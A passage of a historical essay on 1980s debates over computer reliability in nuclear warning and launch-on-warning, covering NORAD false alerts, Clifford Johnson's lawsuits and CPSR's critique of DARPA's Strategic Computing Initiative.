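Official judgments of the danger varied. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people caught the machine's mistake. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and its officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Borning agreed with the senators that the country had been nowhere near launching its missiles.

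These judgments can all be true, since the preparations could have alarmed the Soviet Union even if no American ordered a launch. On 3 June, about 100 B-52 crews had received orders to start their engines. Pentagon officials said they saw no rise in Soviet readiness in response. Thomas Ross, an assistant secretary of defense, answered "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked whether alerts on the two sides might reinforce each other.

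The Pentagon said it would not have disclosed these failures if hints of them had not leaked to the press. The leaks led to the Senate inquiry. NORAD had made or planned its main repairs before CPSR adopted its name, so the campaigners cannot take credit for them. GAO found that false events were still occurring in 1985 despite the repairs, according to the summary of its testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

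### How much an alert should be believed

Opponents of launch on warning also cited a much larger number, the 3,703 routine missile display conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted from January 1979 to June 1980, or about 6.8 a day. At a Ninth Circuit appeal hearing in one of Clifford Johnson's lawsuits against launch on warning, his lawyer used this figure as evidence of thousands of false alerts a year (*Johnson vs. Weinberger*, transcript, 1985).

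None of the 3,703 routine conferences came from a computer fault. They dealt with physical events that the sensors had really detected, or with changes to the sensors themselves. Their number is a measure of how much sorting people had to do, and it rose from about four a day in 1979 to almost 12 a day in the first half of 1980. Officers also held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days, and four threat assessment conferences, about one every 137 days.

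How much an officer should trust a serious alert depends on how often false ones occur and how likely an attack was before the alert. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alert occurs on one day in 1,000 and a real attack on one day in 1,000,000, and that a real attack always produces an alert. In a million days, there would be about 1,000 false alerts and one real one, so about 0.1% of alerts would be real.

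Now suppose that a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one day in 1,000. A million such days would bring about 1,000 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about half the alerts would be real, even though the computers are no better or worse than before. If *a* is the daily chance of an attack and *f* the daily chance of a serious false alert, and both are small, the probability that an alert is real is about *a*/(*a* + *f*). If *f* is one in 137, as the count of threat assessment conferences suggests, that probability falls to about 0.01% in calm times and 12% in the crisis.

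In 1960, the moon set off a radar in Greenland, and NORAD's system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Smith wrote that officers doubted the warning because international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. During a crisis they would have had less reason for doubt, and Borning expected them to be less ready to blame the computer.

A second kind of sensor would help a great deal. If the radars wrongly confirmed only one in 1,000 of the false alerts in the first example, a confirmed false alert would occur on one day in a million. A confirmed alert would then be real about half the time in calm periods and 99.9% of the time in the crisis. But these figures hold only if the two kinds of sensor fail independently. Borning advised scepticism about such calculations, citing the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single cable-tray fire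 in 1975 disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

### Smith on the limits of proof

Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, held at a congress of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in Budapest in the summer of 1985. Researchers in program verification were using mathematics to prove programs "correct", and the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on the field over ten years. Smith asked whether people could sleep more easily if the programs for an automatic launch-on-warning system were proved correct, and he answered no.

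His argument depends on distinguishing the world, a model of it, a specification and a program. The model simplifies the world by leaving most things out. A traffic light, for example, may work from a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to set off a detector under the road, so it may never register a bicycle. The specification describes in the model's terms what the system should achieve, such as delivering milk to every shop by the shortest route. The program lists the steps, such as driving four blocks north and then turning right. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

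A program can be proved to meet its specification even if the specification doesn't express what people wanted. Smith imagined a program that takes a number and finds two others whose product is that number. The programmer enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The answer satisfies the specification, so the proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. If the programmer adds that condition, the program may return -1 and -14. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness. He proposed "relative consistency" instead, because such proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree.

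The other gap lies between the model and the world, and he said that nobody had a theory of it. The 1960 warning system failed because its designers had left the moon out of their model, a mistake that a proof would probably not have revealed. Simulations do not close this gap, because engineers build them from models too. People usually come to trust a program after it has worked for a long time in real use, where some failures can be tolerated, but nobody can test a system for fighting a nuclear war that way.

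The available proof methods also could not handle a system as large as NORAD's. Smith wrote that they could verify programs of at most several hundred lines, while GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in NORAD's system. That was a limit of the methods of 1985, but his point about models would hold even if researchers could verify programs of any size. Later work on accidents supports him. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, concluded that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. The blogger egdaylight presented her conclusion alongside Smith's paper.

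Smith showed that no proof can guarantee good behaviour, but that result does not establish how likely a failure is. People fly on airliners without such a guarantee. His argument justifies a ban on automatic launch only with the added premises that a single failure could be catastrophic and that nobody can learn the system's faults by using it.

Smith accepted that his argument also applies to people, because human reasoning depends on partial models too. He wrote that people should be uneasy about a computer deciding within seconds to annihilate Europe, and uneasy "for very similar reasons" about a person deciding that quickly. He thought people had an advantage over the machines of his day, because we expect a soldier to use judgment when orders do not fit the situation, and sometimes to disobey. But judgment takes time, so he suggested treaties to slow the weapons down. Requiring a person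 to approve every launch would not have satisfied him if that person had only seconds to decide. Weizenbaum held that a computer could never be fit to decide, whereas Smith allowed that someone might build a responsible computer in a thousand years, though he added that even this one would sometimes do the wrong thing.

### Borning on warning systems in a crisis

Borning presented an early version of his study to the same physicians' organisation in 1984. The magazine Computers and People (1985) put his argument on its cover, and the full article appeared in the *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. He argued that a system whose failure might help to start a nuclear war must meet a higher standard than any other. He thought there was considerable doubt whether anyone could make military systems reliable enough, though he did not try to prove that they would fail.

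Some of the faults Borning listed were ordinary bad engineering. NORAD was using machines designed in the mid-1960s, mainly for batch processing. GAO had already explained that NORAD had them because the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made it adopt the military's standard computers in 1970. Those computers could not meet NORAD's needs, and 49 specific requirements for missile warning had to wait. Borning also retold a story from the writer Daniel Ford, who had asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate his direct telephone line to the Pentagon. The general picked up the receiver and nothing happened. He explained afterwards that he had not known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

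Money and better methods could cure faults like these, but Borning was more concerned about the ones that would remain. Like Smith, he thought the hardest problem was specifying what a system should do in circumstances its designers had not imagined. He also cited an estimate that 20 to 50% of program fixes introduce a new error. The space shuttle had four main flight computers running the same software in case one failed, but the extra computers made the system more complicated and gave it a new way to fail. A repair to an earlier timing fault created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not be properly synchronised when switched on, and this delayed the first launch.

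He also argued that the American and Soviet forces had become a single system, because each watched and reacted to the other. In peacetime, human checks could absorb an error or two. In a crisis, both sides would be on alert and unrelated events could look like parts of one plan. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. An American general reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for one massive nuclear attack. No one could safely test how the computerised systems of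 the 1980s would behave in such a crisis, since a realistic test would require putting both countries on high alert at once.

Borning's main opponent in the debate over launch on warning was Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant. Garwin had proposed a system that the government would switch on only if its missile submarines became vulnerable. If satellites detected a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded command could arm them in flight. Planners would fix the response in advance, so national leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. By Garwin's calculation, the risk of random noise imitating the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second, even if the missiles received 1,000 stray signals a minute.

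Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it most misleading, because it left out everything else that could go wrong. The scheme relied on one kind of sensor, so satellite and radar warnings could no longer be checked against each other. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles coming and might fire back, and Borning thought launching them unarmed did not reduce this danger. He also criticised activating launch on warning only in a crisis, as he thought any government that adopted the policy would almost certainly do. The government would be admitting that the warning system was not fully reliable, then depending on it when caution was most needed.

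Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, had suggested the opposite policy, which he called "no immediate second use". The United States would hold back any nuclear retaliation for 24 hours after an attack. Borning thought this would make a crisis much more stable. But it would work only if the means of sending orders survived that long, and he was not sure they would.

### Taking the case to the public and the profession

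CPSR's Boston chapter made a slide show about the dangers of launch on warning, and members toured the country with a slide and audio show about computers in war. The public had recently become enthusiastic about computers. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter remarked that Time magazine had just put the personal computer on its cover instead of a man of the year.

The profession gave CPSR a mixed reception. The organisers of a major computing conference refused it a booth, but Ornstein presented a paper, *Social dimensions of reliability of complex systems* (Ornstein, 1984), at the 1984 annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. John McCarthy, who had defended artificial intelligence against Weizenbaum, responded to the group's name with a different idea of responsibility in a short note, *Computer Professionals for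 Social Responsibility* (McCarthy, 1984). He wrote that computer professionals should recognise the many opportunities to improve society with computers and help to realise them. He complained that organisations, especially in the public sector, mostly used computers to do their old work more cheaply.

The ACM's public statement on computer failure, also from 1984, rejected calls that some members had made since the Vietnam War for the association to speak out against military uses of computing and research paid for by the Defense Department. In *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (2025), the historian Devin Kennedy traces the statement to a wider worry about society's dependence on computers, which two official studies had described in 1981. According to Kennedy, its drafters wanted to strengthen confidence in the reliability of computer systems and encourage professional concern for the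 people whom failures might harm.

CPSR and the ACM both believed that computers fail and that this gives computer scientists a duty to the public. The ACM took this as a reason to build better systems. CPSR's campaigners thought that some systems should not exist at all, but the reliability argument alone could not convince their colleagues of that, because an engineer could accept everything said about the 1980 chip and respond by building a better message checker.

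### The official replies

Officials answered that people always checked the warning. Hart and Goldwater wrote that trained staff judged the data at every step, and that only they could order any action in response. The record of 1979 and 1980 supports this, and Borning agreed that human judgment had played an essential part. But he argued that in a crisis officers would have less reason to doubt the screens and, under launch on warning, very little time to do so.

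The two senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the 3 June data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. Staff would need checklists under such pressure, but no checklist could cover every case, and the senators wondered whether the training struck the right balance between following the list and using judgment. They also recommended keeping the officers who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. Launch on warning would leave very little time between those two decisions.

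Officials also argued that the option to launch deterred an attack. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told Congress that launch on warning was an option "we have and must maintain", because an enemy could not be sure that the United States would not use it. In 1983 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, John Vessey, told senators that the new MX missiles would be vulnerable in their silos only if the country waited out an attack. They would not say whether it intended to. According to the Ninth Circuit transcript of the 1985 hearing in Johnson's case, a judge suggested that the technology to respond would be a powerful deterrent, and the government's lawyer agreed.

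In this reply, officials weighed the risk of computer failure, which they did not dispute, against the benefit of deterrence. That benefit may be real even if no president would ever launch on warning, since a Soviet planner only has to fear it. But Blair told Congress that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because their commanders had little confidence that they could absorb an attack and then retaliate. If he was right, the forces were prepared to use the option, and officers might have felt great pressure to do so. The benefit was also smaller than the officials implied, because submarines at sea could retaliate even if every silo was lost. American doctrine nevertheless required land-based missiles, bombers and submarines each to be able to retaliate. Borning therefore saw launch on warning as a symptom of the belief that missiles in fixed silos were indispensable.

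The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land than the United States did, so it had more reason to launch early. Its defence minister denied in 1983 that it was adopting launch on warning, but the Pentagon reported that Soviet crews practised launching under tight time limits. Borning could not find out whether the Soviet warning system had produced false alarms like the American ones. The campaigners could study and criticise only the American half of what he called a single system. Even if the United States had completely renounced launch on warning, the Soviet Union could still have launched on a false alarm.

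## Clifford Johnson's lawsuits against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked the federal courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. CPSR backed him. He sued Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and lost on appeal in 1985, then brought a second suit and lost again in 1988.

### The complaint

Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, read out his definition of a launch-on-warning capability at the first appeal hearing, according to the Ninth Circuit transcript. The definition covered any set of procedures under which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in retaliation after "an electronically generated warning of attacking missiles", but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. By hostilities she meant actual fighting, with guns or nuclear warheads. She agreed that the complaint would therefore no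 longer apply if the country was already at war.

Johnson's first claim was that launch on warning takes from Congress its power to declare war, because a launch in response to a possibly false warning would start a nuclear war before Congress could vote. His second was that the Constitution gives the president the power to wage war, and launch on warning delegates that power to a computer and removes the president's discretion. When a judge asked whether Congress could cure these objections, Brisson said that it could cure only the first.

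The second claim is close to the argument from principle, since even a computer that never failed would not be the president. The claim has four steps:

1. The Constitution entrusts command of the armed forces to the president.
2. Command includes using discretion about whether to fire.
3. Procedures for launching on an electronic warning leave no room for that discretion.
4. The president may not give it away, and Congress may not permit the president to do so.

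The third step is the weakest. Johnson's definition included any launch that followed an electronic warning, even one that a president ordered after studying the evidence for five minutes. That president might decide too hastily but would still be making the decision. The step works for a system that fires by itself, and perhaps for procedures so rigid that the president's approval is a formality. Even then, the government could reply that a president who gives an advance order to launch missiles on a certain signal has already used discretion.

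Brisson asked for a declaration that the policy was unconstitutional, not for an injunction. Johnson relied on public reports and officials' open threats, and did not intend to call military witnesses to describe their current orders. Brisson suggested that if the court made the declaration, members of the armed forces might feel ready to testify, and that their evidence could support an injunction later.

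### The political question doctrine

The district court dismissed the suit on 18 July 1984, before the government had answered the complaint. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the judge said the case raised "political issues" that courts are not competent to decide.

Under the political question doctrine, federal courts refuse to decide certain disputes because they are for Congress or the president to settle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* traces the idea to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that established the courts' power to strike down laws. The doctrine's modern form comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a challenge to how Tennessee divided its legislative districts.

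The Supreme Court listed six criteria in *Baker*, and a political question must meet at least one of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first is a "textually demonstrable constitutional commitment" of the issue to another branch, meaning that the Constitution assigns the matter to Congress or the president. The second is a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards", meaning legal rules by which a judge could decide the case. The other four concern policy choices unsuited to judges, disrespect for another branch, an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made, and the embarrassment of conflicting official answers. A case about politics does not necessarily raise a political question. In *Baker* itself, the Court held that the doctrine did not bar the suit, according to the UMKC School of Law's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial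 Power*.

Johnson had a reasonable answer to the first criterion. The Constitution gives war powers to the elected branches but divides them between Congress and the president, and his first claim was about that division. The second criterion was harder to answer, because a judge ruling in his favour would have had to say how much evidence of an attack a president needs before firing back.

A suit against the deployment of American cruise missiles in Europe failed the same month. The plaintiffs included two members of Congress and women from the peace camp at Greenham Common, an American air base in England. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which brought the suit, says in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* that the court never discussed the merits. The Second Circuit (1985) noted in its opinion on the appeal that the trial judge had found no manageable standards for ruling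 on missile deployments.

### The hearing of July 1985

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard Johnson's appeal in San Francisco on 10 July 1985. One of them soon told Brisson it would help him if she talked about *Baker v. Carr*.

She turned to lawsuits against the Vietnam War. She argued that courts had stayed out of that war because Congress had implicitly approved it by passing the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and funding the fighting. Congress had never explicitly approved launch on warning. The distinction was sensible, but one case she cited as a success, *Mottola v. Nixon*, was a poor precedent because the Ninth Circuit had overturned the trial court's ruling in 1972. Judge Trask's opinion, which Justia reproduces, called the alleged injury contingent and speculative and the case no more than hypothetical, and Johnson later lost for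 much the same reason.

John Penrose, for the government, began by saying that the issue was whether launch on warning belonged before a court, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that a president may commit forces to limited conflicts without a declaration of war. When a judge asked whether firing nuclear missiles would be limited military action, Penrose said that it would be limited in time. The judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". Penrose also said that nobody who seriously considered nuclear war expected a formal declaration first.

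One judge thought that Penrose was missing the basic theory, and restated it. With a launch-on-warning capability, the country could commit an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone", because the government would have turned the decision over to a computer. Adopting the capability would therefore be a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain events occurred, and in effect a declaration of war by the president without Congress.

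This is a better argument than Brisson's because it starts from the premise that someone does decide, and the question is who had the authority to do so. But it also makes the objection about Congress instead of computers. If the fault is that the president acted alone, Congress could fix it by voting for the system, and the computer could then launch lawfully. Brisson had denied that Congress could make the delegation lawful.

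Penrose was not sure that this was the plaintiff's theory. He answered that Congress had necessarily approved any such capability by funding it, but a judge objected that an appropriation is not approval. Penrose did not defend the delegation to computers itself. He described it as one form of the plaintiff's theory and argued that the whole subject was military and diplomatic, and so belonged to the other branches of government. But he conceded that courts could decide, in a proper case, whether a president was waging war unconstitutionally.

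A judge then posed a hypothetical based on Pearl Harbor. Suppose that around 1940 a large number of aircraft from a country with which relations were very tense flew over American soil, and observers identified them as bombers. Would the president have to wait until the bombs fell and Congress met before sending up interceptors? Penrose said the president would not have to wait, and would not need to convene Congress before attacking the airfield the bombers had come from.

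The hypothetical draws on an old distinction between defensive and offensive war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Rulings on the War Power*, early administrations understood this distinction, and George Washington's officials knew that without Congress they could take only defensive action against Native Americans on the frontier. On this view, a president may repel an attack without asking anyone. Launching in response to a missile warning looks defensive if the warning is true, but starts a war if it is false. The judge had avoided this problem by assuming that the bombers were real. He acknowledged that his example might be unrealistic in the modern world, and that missiles could arrive within minutes, leaving no time for human judgment. The fear, he said, was that "we'll start the war rather than defend ourselves".

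Penrose replied with the example of a missile fired from a submarine off Washington, which he said might land in three minutes, or in 90 seconds a year later. He argued that, under Johnson's theory, the Constitution would stop the president and Congress from jointly building any means of responding to it. This was a fair objection to Johnson's claim that launch on warning would be unconstitutional even if Congress approved it, but it did not address his first claim, which Congress could satisfy by voting.

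The judges were not much impressed by the reliability argument. One accepted without challenge that machines make mistakes, but later remarked that this is true of every machine people use, including cars.

When a judge asked whether it mattered if the missiles launched on warning were meant to intercept other missiles or to hit a hostile country, Brisson also conceded that it did. She said that the complaint covered only retaliatory missiles and that even Star Wars fell outside the declaration Johnson wanted. This concession fits the claim about Congress, since shooting down an incoming missile does not obviously start a war. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the Constitution forbids a president to hand military judgment to a computer, because the missile's purpose seems irrelevant to that claim. The restriction to peacetime raises the same problem, since a computer that fires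 during a war takes just as much discretion from the president.

### The missing policy

The judges pressed Brisson hardest on whether a launch-on-warning capability existed. One said he did not read the complaint as alleging that it did. "Oh, we are," she answered, but she called it "openly threatened and certainly possible". The judge said anything was possible and he needed something more concrete. He asked whether the government was still developing the capability and might use it at some point. She agreed, then said that the equipment was already there, that the rest was a matter of procedures and orders, and that Johnson might need to amend the complaint.

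Her difficulty was real, because a launch-on-warning policy consists of orders about how to use radars and missiles, and those orders were secret. The equipment can exist without the policy. She had reminded the court that judges must treat the facts in a complaint as true at this stage, but that rule helps only a plaintiff who states them clearly.

In November 1985 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, but on a different ground than the district court had. According to the Los Angeles Times, there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot issue "advisory" opinions, which say what the law would be if something happened. Officials stayed vague about the policy to deter the Soviet Union, and this also left Johnson without a policy to challenge. Penrose had defended a similar vagueness at the hearing, noting that the United States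 declined to rule out striking first and that some people valued the resulting uncertainty.

### The second suit

Johnson sued again, this time defining launch on warning as procedures for firing "nonrecoverable" nuclear missiles on a valid warning of Soviet missiles in flight, before anyone had unequivocally confirmed that one had detonated and directly injured the United States or its allies. The new definition dropped the reference to hostilities, so it could apply even during a conventional war.

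Johnson kept his claims about the powers of Congress and the president, and added that the policy threatened his life and property in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. In a footnote he invoked an environmental law and the United Nations Charter, but his brief did not argue these points and the judges ignored them. The district court again ruled that the case raised a political question and dismissed it in April 1987.

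The Ninth Circuit rejected Johnson's appeal on 27 June 1988, according to Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law*. Judge Beezer's opinion in *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* (1988) rested entirely on standing, the rule about who may bring a case. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an actual injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a court order would probably remedy.

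Johnson relied on two earlier cases in which plaintiffs had won standing to sue, but Beezer found both different from Johnson's. In one, the plaintiffs faced immediate environmental and aesthetic harm. In the other, the plaintiff was suing an electric utility, lived in the region concerned and used the power the utility produced there. Beezer considered Johnson's injury hypothetical and "pervasively shared" with everyone else, and wrote that such complaints belong with the elected branches.

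He also dismissed the basis on which CPSR's members claimed a right to be heard, calling Johnson's professional insight into launch on warning "irrelevant" because expertise and long concern about a problem do not give anyone a personal stake in it. To sue, computer scientists had to show that the danger threatened them more than other people, so the greater understanding of it that they could claim in public did not help their case.

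Johnson's suit depended on both of the campaigners' arguments. He needed the one about reliability to show that he was in danger, and the one about authority to show that the danger came from a breach of the Constitution. The judges found the danger too speculative and did not consider whether the Constitution had been breached.

Publishing the launch procedures would have removed the obstacle Johnson faced in 1985 but not the one he faced in 1988, since an accidental nuclear war would still have threatened everyone alike. In March 1988 the same court let local residents sue over a narrower complaint, about radio towers that the Air Force was building to keep working through nuclear explosions, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988). The residents had alleged specific harm to people who lived near the towers or used the land. The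 judges also found no political question, because the residents did not challenge defence policy as a whole. But the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war before installing the towers.

The government won every round of Johnson's two suits, but no ruling decided whether a president may lawfully delegate a launch to a computer. The district court twice declined to decide the issue because it considered it a political question, and the first appeal failed for lack of an official policy. In 1988 Beezer wrote that the court did not need to decide whether Johnson's challenge raised a political question, because Johnson lacked standing.

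The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, later sued the United States for failing to negotiate disarmament as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. In *The Republic of the Marshall Islands v. The United States of America*, the federal trial court for the Northern District of California cited the 1988 decision in Johnson's case when it held that a general fear of future nuclear use was not a concrete injury. It also cited a 1960 decision against plaintiffs who had tried to stop nuclear tests and who shared their injury with "all mankind". The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017), partly because the claims raised political questions.

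## The dispute over DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

Clifford Johnson lost his first appeal because he could not show the judges the policy he was challenging. CPSR had an easier task in opposing the Strategic Computing Initiative because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had published its plan for this programme in artificial intelligence and advanced computing, including what it wanted machines to do.

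### The plan of October 1983

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, proposed building computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. It put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, with $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. Military projects would take about a sixth of the money for those three years. More than half would go to the underlying technology, and most of the rest to shared equipment and services.

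The planners drew the programme as a stack of layers. The bottom layer consisted of networks, research machines and services for making prototype chips quickly. The next was microelectronics, first in silicon and later in gallium arsenide, which uses little power and resists radiation. Above that were computers designed to work on many parts of a problem at once, which would run software for vision, speech, language, navigation and reasoning. The military applications were at the top. DARPA expected them to "pull" the development of the other layers, because each application needed abilities that no computer yet had.

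Much of the software would consist of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, as MYCIN did for bacterial infections. DARPA liked them partly because people could change the rules quickly. It gave the example of a radar that had tracked aircraft automatically in a recent war. When enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions, the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. The solution was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not add it to the radar's software. Programmers at home had to write new software and fly it out, which took several days.

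DARPA proposed a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army that would travel up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route from digital maps, steer around obstacles, identify targets and report what it found. Its navigation system would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second, whereas existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. By DARPA's figures, the vision system would need a computer at least 250 times faster than the most powerful conventional ones.

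The Air Force's project was a "pilot's associate", a set of expert systems in the cockpit that would take spoken commands, detect early signs of a malfunction and handle routine chores. The Navy would get a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would list the enemy's possible intentions, rank them by likelihood, propose courses of action and simulate how each might turn out. DARPA estimated that the system would need about 20,000 rules.

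### What DARPA would leave to machines

The Navy's system would recommend courses of action. The commander would choose one, and the computer would then write the operation plan and send it out. The pilot's associate would mostly advise and assist, but it would also start some actions on its own "when prearranged". A pilot might tell it in advance, for example, to adjust the controls if combat damaged a wing.

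DARPA planned to use the land vehicle for scouting, but it listed "weapons delivery" among the missions such vehicles could support. In the introduction to its plan, it also imagined completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles on "complex, far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions". It expected machines to do complex tasks with little or no human help, giving people more time to set objectives and make the most important judgments.

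A passage on defence against nuclear missiles alarmed the critics most. DARPA wrote that such a defence would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems", even though the factors affecting its decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. DARPA offered this as an extreme example of a general difficulty. Missile defence was not one of the three projects, but DARPA later named it as a possible use for the technology behind the Navy's system. It also acknowledged that commanders were worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly.

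DARPA's descriptions of the three projects did not include computer control of nuclear missiles, nor did they require a person to approve each use of weapons by an armed vehicle.

### The objections of Ornstein, Smith and Suchman

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman of CPSR published their critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. The *Communications of the ACM* printed a version in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted it a few months later. They objected to relying on computers for decisions in critical military situations, but not to military projects as such, and they accepted that artificial intelligence was an important new technology.

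Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued that weapons were growing more powerful, planning was moving further away from the fighting in time and place, and battles were getting faster, so a miscalculation could have enormous effects before anyone could correct it. In their summary of DARPA's reasoning, faster battles require more computers, but existing computers cannot handle the unexpected, so commanders have to fall back on people. People cannot keep up without computers, so the country needs better computers. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought DARPA had given no reason to believe that better computers would solve the problem. There might be no way to make reliable decisions under such conditions, "with computers or with humans". They added that military technology had helped create the speed and complexity that DARPA now wanted more technology to manage.

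Their central claim was that any computer system, with or without artificial intelligence, responds appropriately only to a limited range of circumstances and may fail in situations nobody anticipated. They cited false alarms in the missile warning system, during which people with judgment and common sense had so far always had enough time to step in.

DARPA hoped that expert systems would be flexible enough to cope with surprises. The three critics answered that this would take common sense as well as expertise. Someone giving a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend can draw on a huge background of experience to deal with them. Nobody knows in advance which part of that experience will matter, and people seldom notice that they are using it, so programmers cannot simply write it down as rules. The critics wrote that the expert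 systems of the time lacked the common sense of even a small child.

They also blamed their own field for raising false hopes. In the 1950s many people expected fully automatic translation soon, but it had still not arrived. When researchers failed to make a program "reason" or "understand", they tended to redefine the word, and outsiders then took their claims literally. The critics thought this had happened at a Senate hearing on space weapons in April 1984, which the Los Angeles Times reported. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said Cooper had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

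In the *Bulletin* article, which Finn and DuPont quote, the three called the risk that a system would act inappropriately in unforeseen situations a "fundamental limit" on reliability. They therefore opposed using artificial intelligence to make decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence".

In places the critics made DARPA's plan look more extreme than it was. They quoted DARPA's list of the Navy system's functions but stopped just before the words that left the choice to the commander. They also wrote that DARPA clearly meant to automate the control of strategic weapons, citing the passage on missile defence, which was about shooting missiles down, not launching them. Their conclusion covered only decisions with potentially devastating results, so it did not rule out a scout vehicle that might drive into a ditch. It applied best to missile defence, which DARPA had mentioned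 but not made one of its projects.

DARPA justified the Navy's system partly by saying that faster warfare was overloading commanders' staffs. But an overloaded staff would have little chance of checking the computer's options, so the commander's choice among them might become a formality. The radar story also did not show that expert systems could deal with surprises on their own. Rules that were easier to change would have shortened the repair, but people had to see the radar fail and work out why before they could change them. If a system failed in the first minutes of a nuclear war, there might be no time to repair it.

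### The case for the programme

Many computer scientists supported the programme, including some at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where CPSR had begun. In *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985), also published in the *Communications of the ACM*, Mark Stefik judged the programme "ambitious, flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound". According to Finn and DuPont, supporters saw a chance to change computer science research for generations, which was what CPSR feared.

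Stefik's verdict and the critics' were partly compatible. A person could think the research worthwhile and still oppose giving its products authority over weapons, and the critics had said that the underlying technology did not concern them. But they objected to DARPA's plan to tie the research closely to military needs and strict timetables. Supporters had to believe that the field could take the money without letting DARPA's purposes determine what it studied.

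The Pentagon also asked its advisory Defense Science Board to examine military uses of the new computers. Joshua Lederberg, one of the Stanford reviewers of Weizenbaum's book, chaired the board's task force. In *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), the task force called DARPA "absolutely right" to drive the research with three specific problems. But its members disagreed about how soon the applications could work and whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat.

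The task force also described a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and battlefield systems. A demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a life-or-death system would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. Acquiring the rules might cost more than the hardware and everything else combined, because someone would first have to understand the human behaviour the program was supposed to imitate. The critics made a similar point about common sense, but they thought no amount of money would make such a system safe to rely on, whereas the task force treated the problem as a very large expense.

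Supporters also argued that the programme would build up the field. The task force counted fewer than ten first-rank university programmes in machine intelligence and urged the Defense Department to support more. DARPA had also found that too few people were trained in artificial intelligence and chip design. It expected its funding to produce more teachers and graduate students, and promised American industry "enormous new commercial markets".

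Some disputed the economic argument. *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books*, Newman's 1984 message to an online discussion group, pointed to an article by Emma Rothschild of MIT, who considered the programme an example of misdirected economic policy. Jon Jacky wrote a chapter on the programme for a 1987 book about computers in war. When he later introduced the chapter in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, he described DARPA as a formerly benevolent sponsor of general research that had become "militant and politicized", and accused computer scientists who defended the programme of evasions.

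### Refusing military money

A researcher who objected to the programme could refuse to work on it, but Pentagon funding was hard to avoid. According to an estimate in a Context Institute article, the Defense Department paid for about two-thirds of American computer science research. Its share of the budget could reach 90% at leading departments such as those of Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

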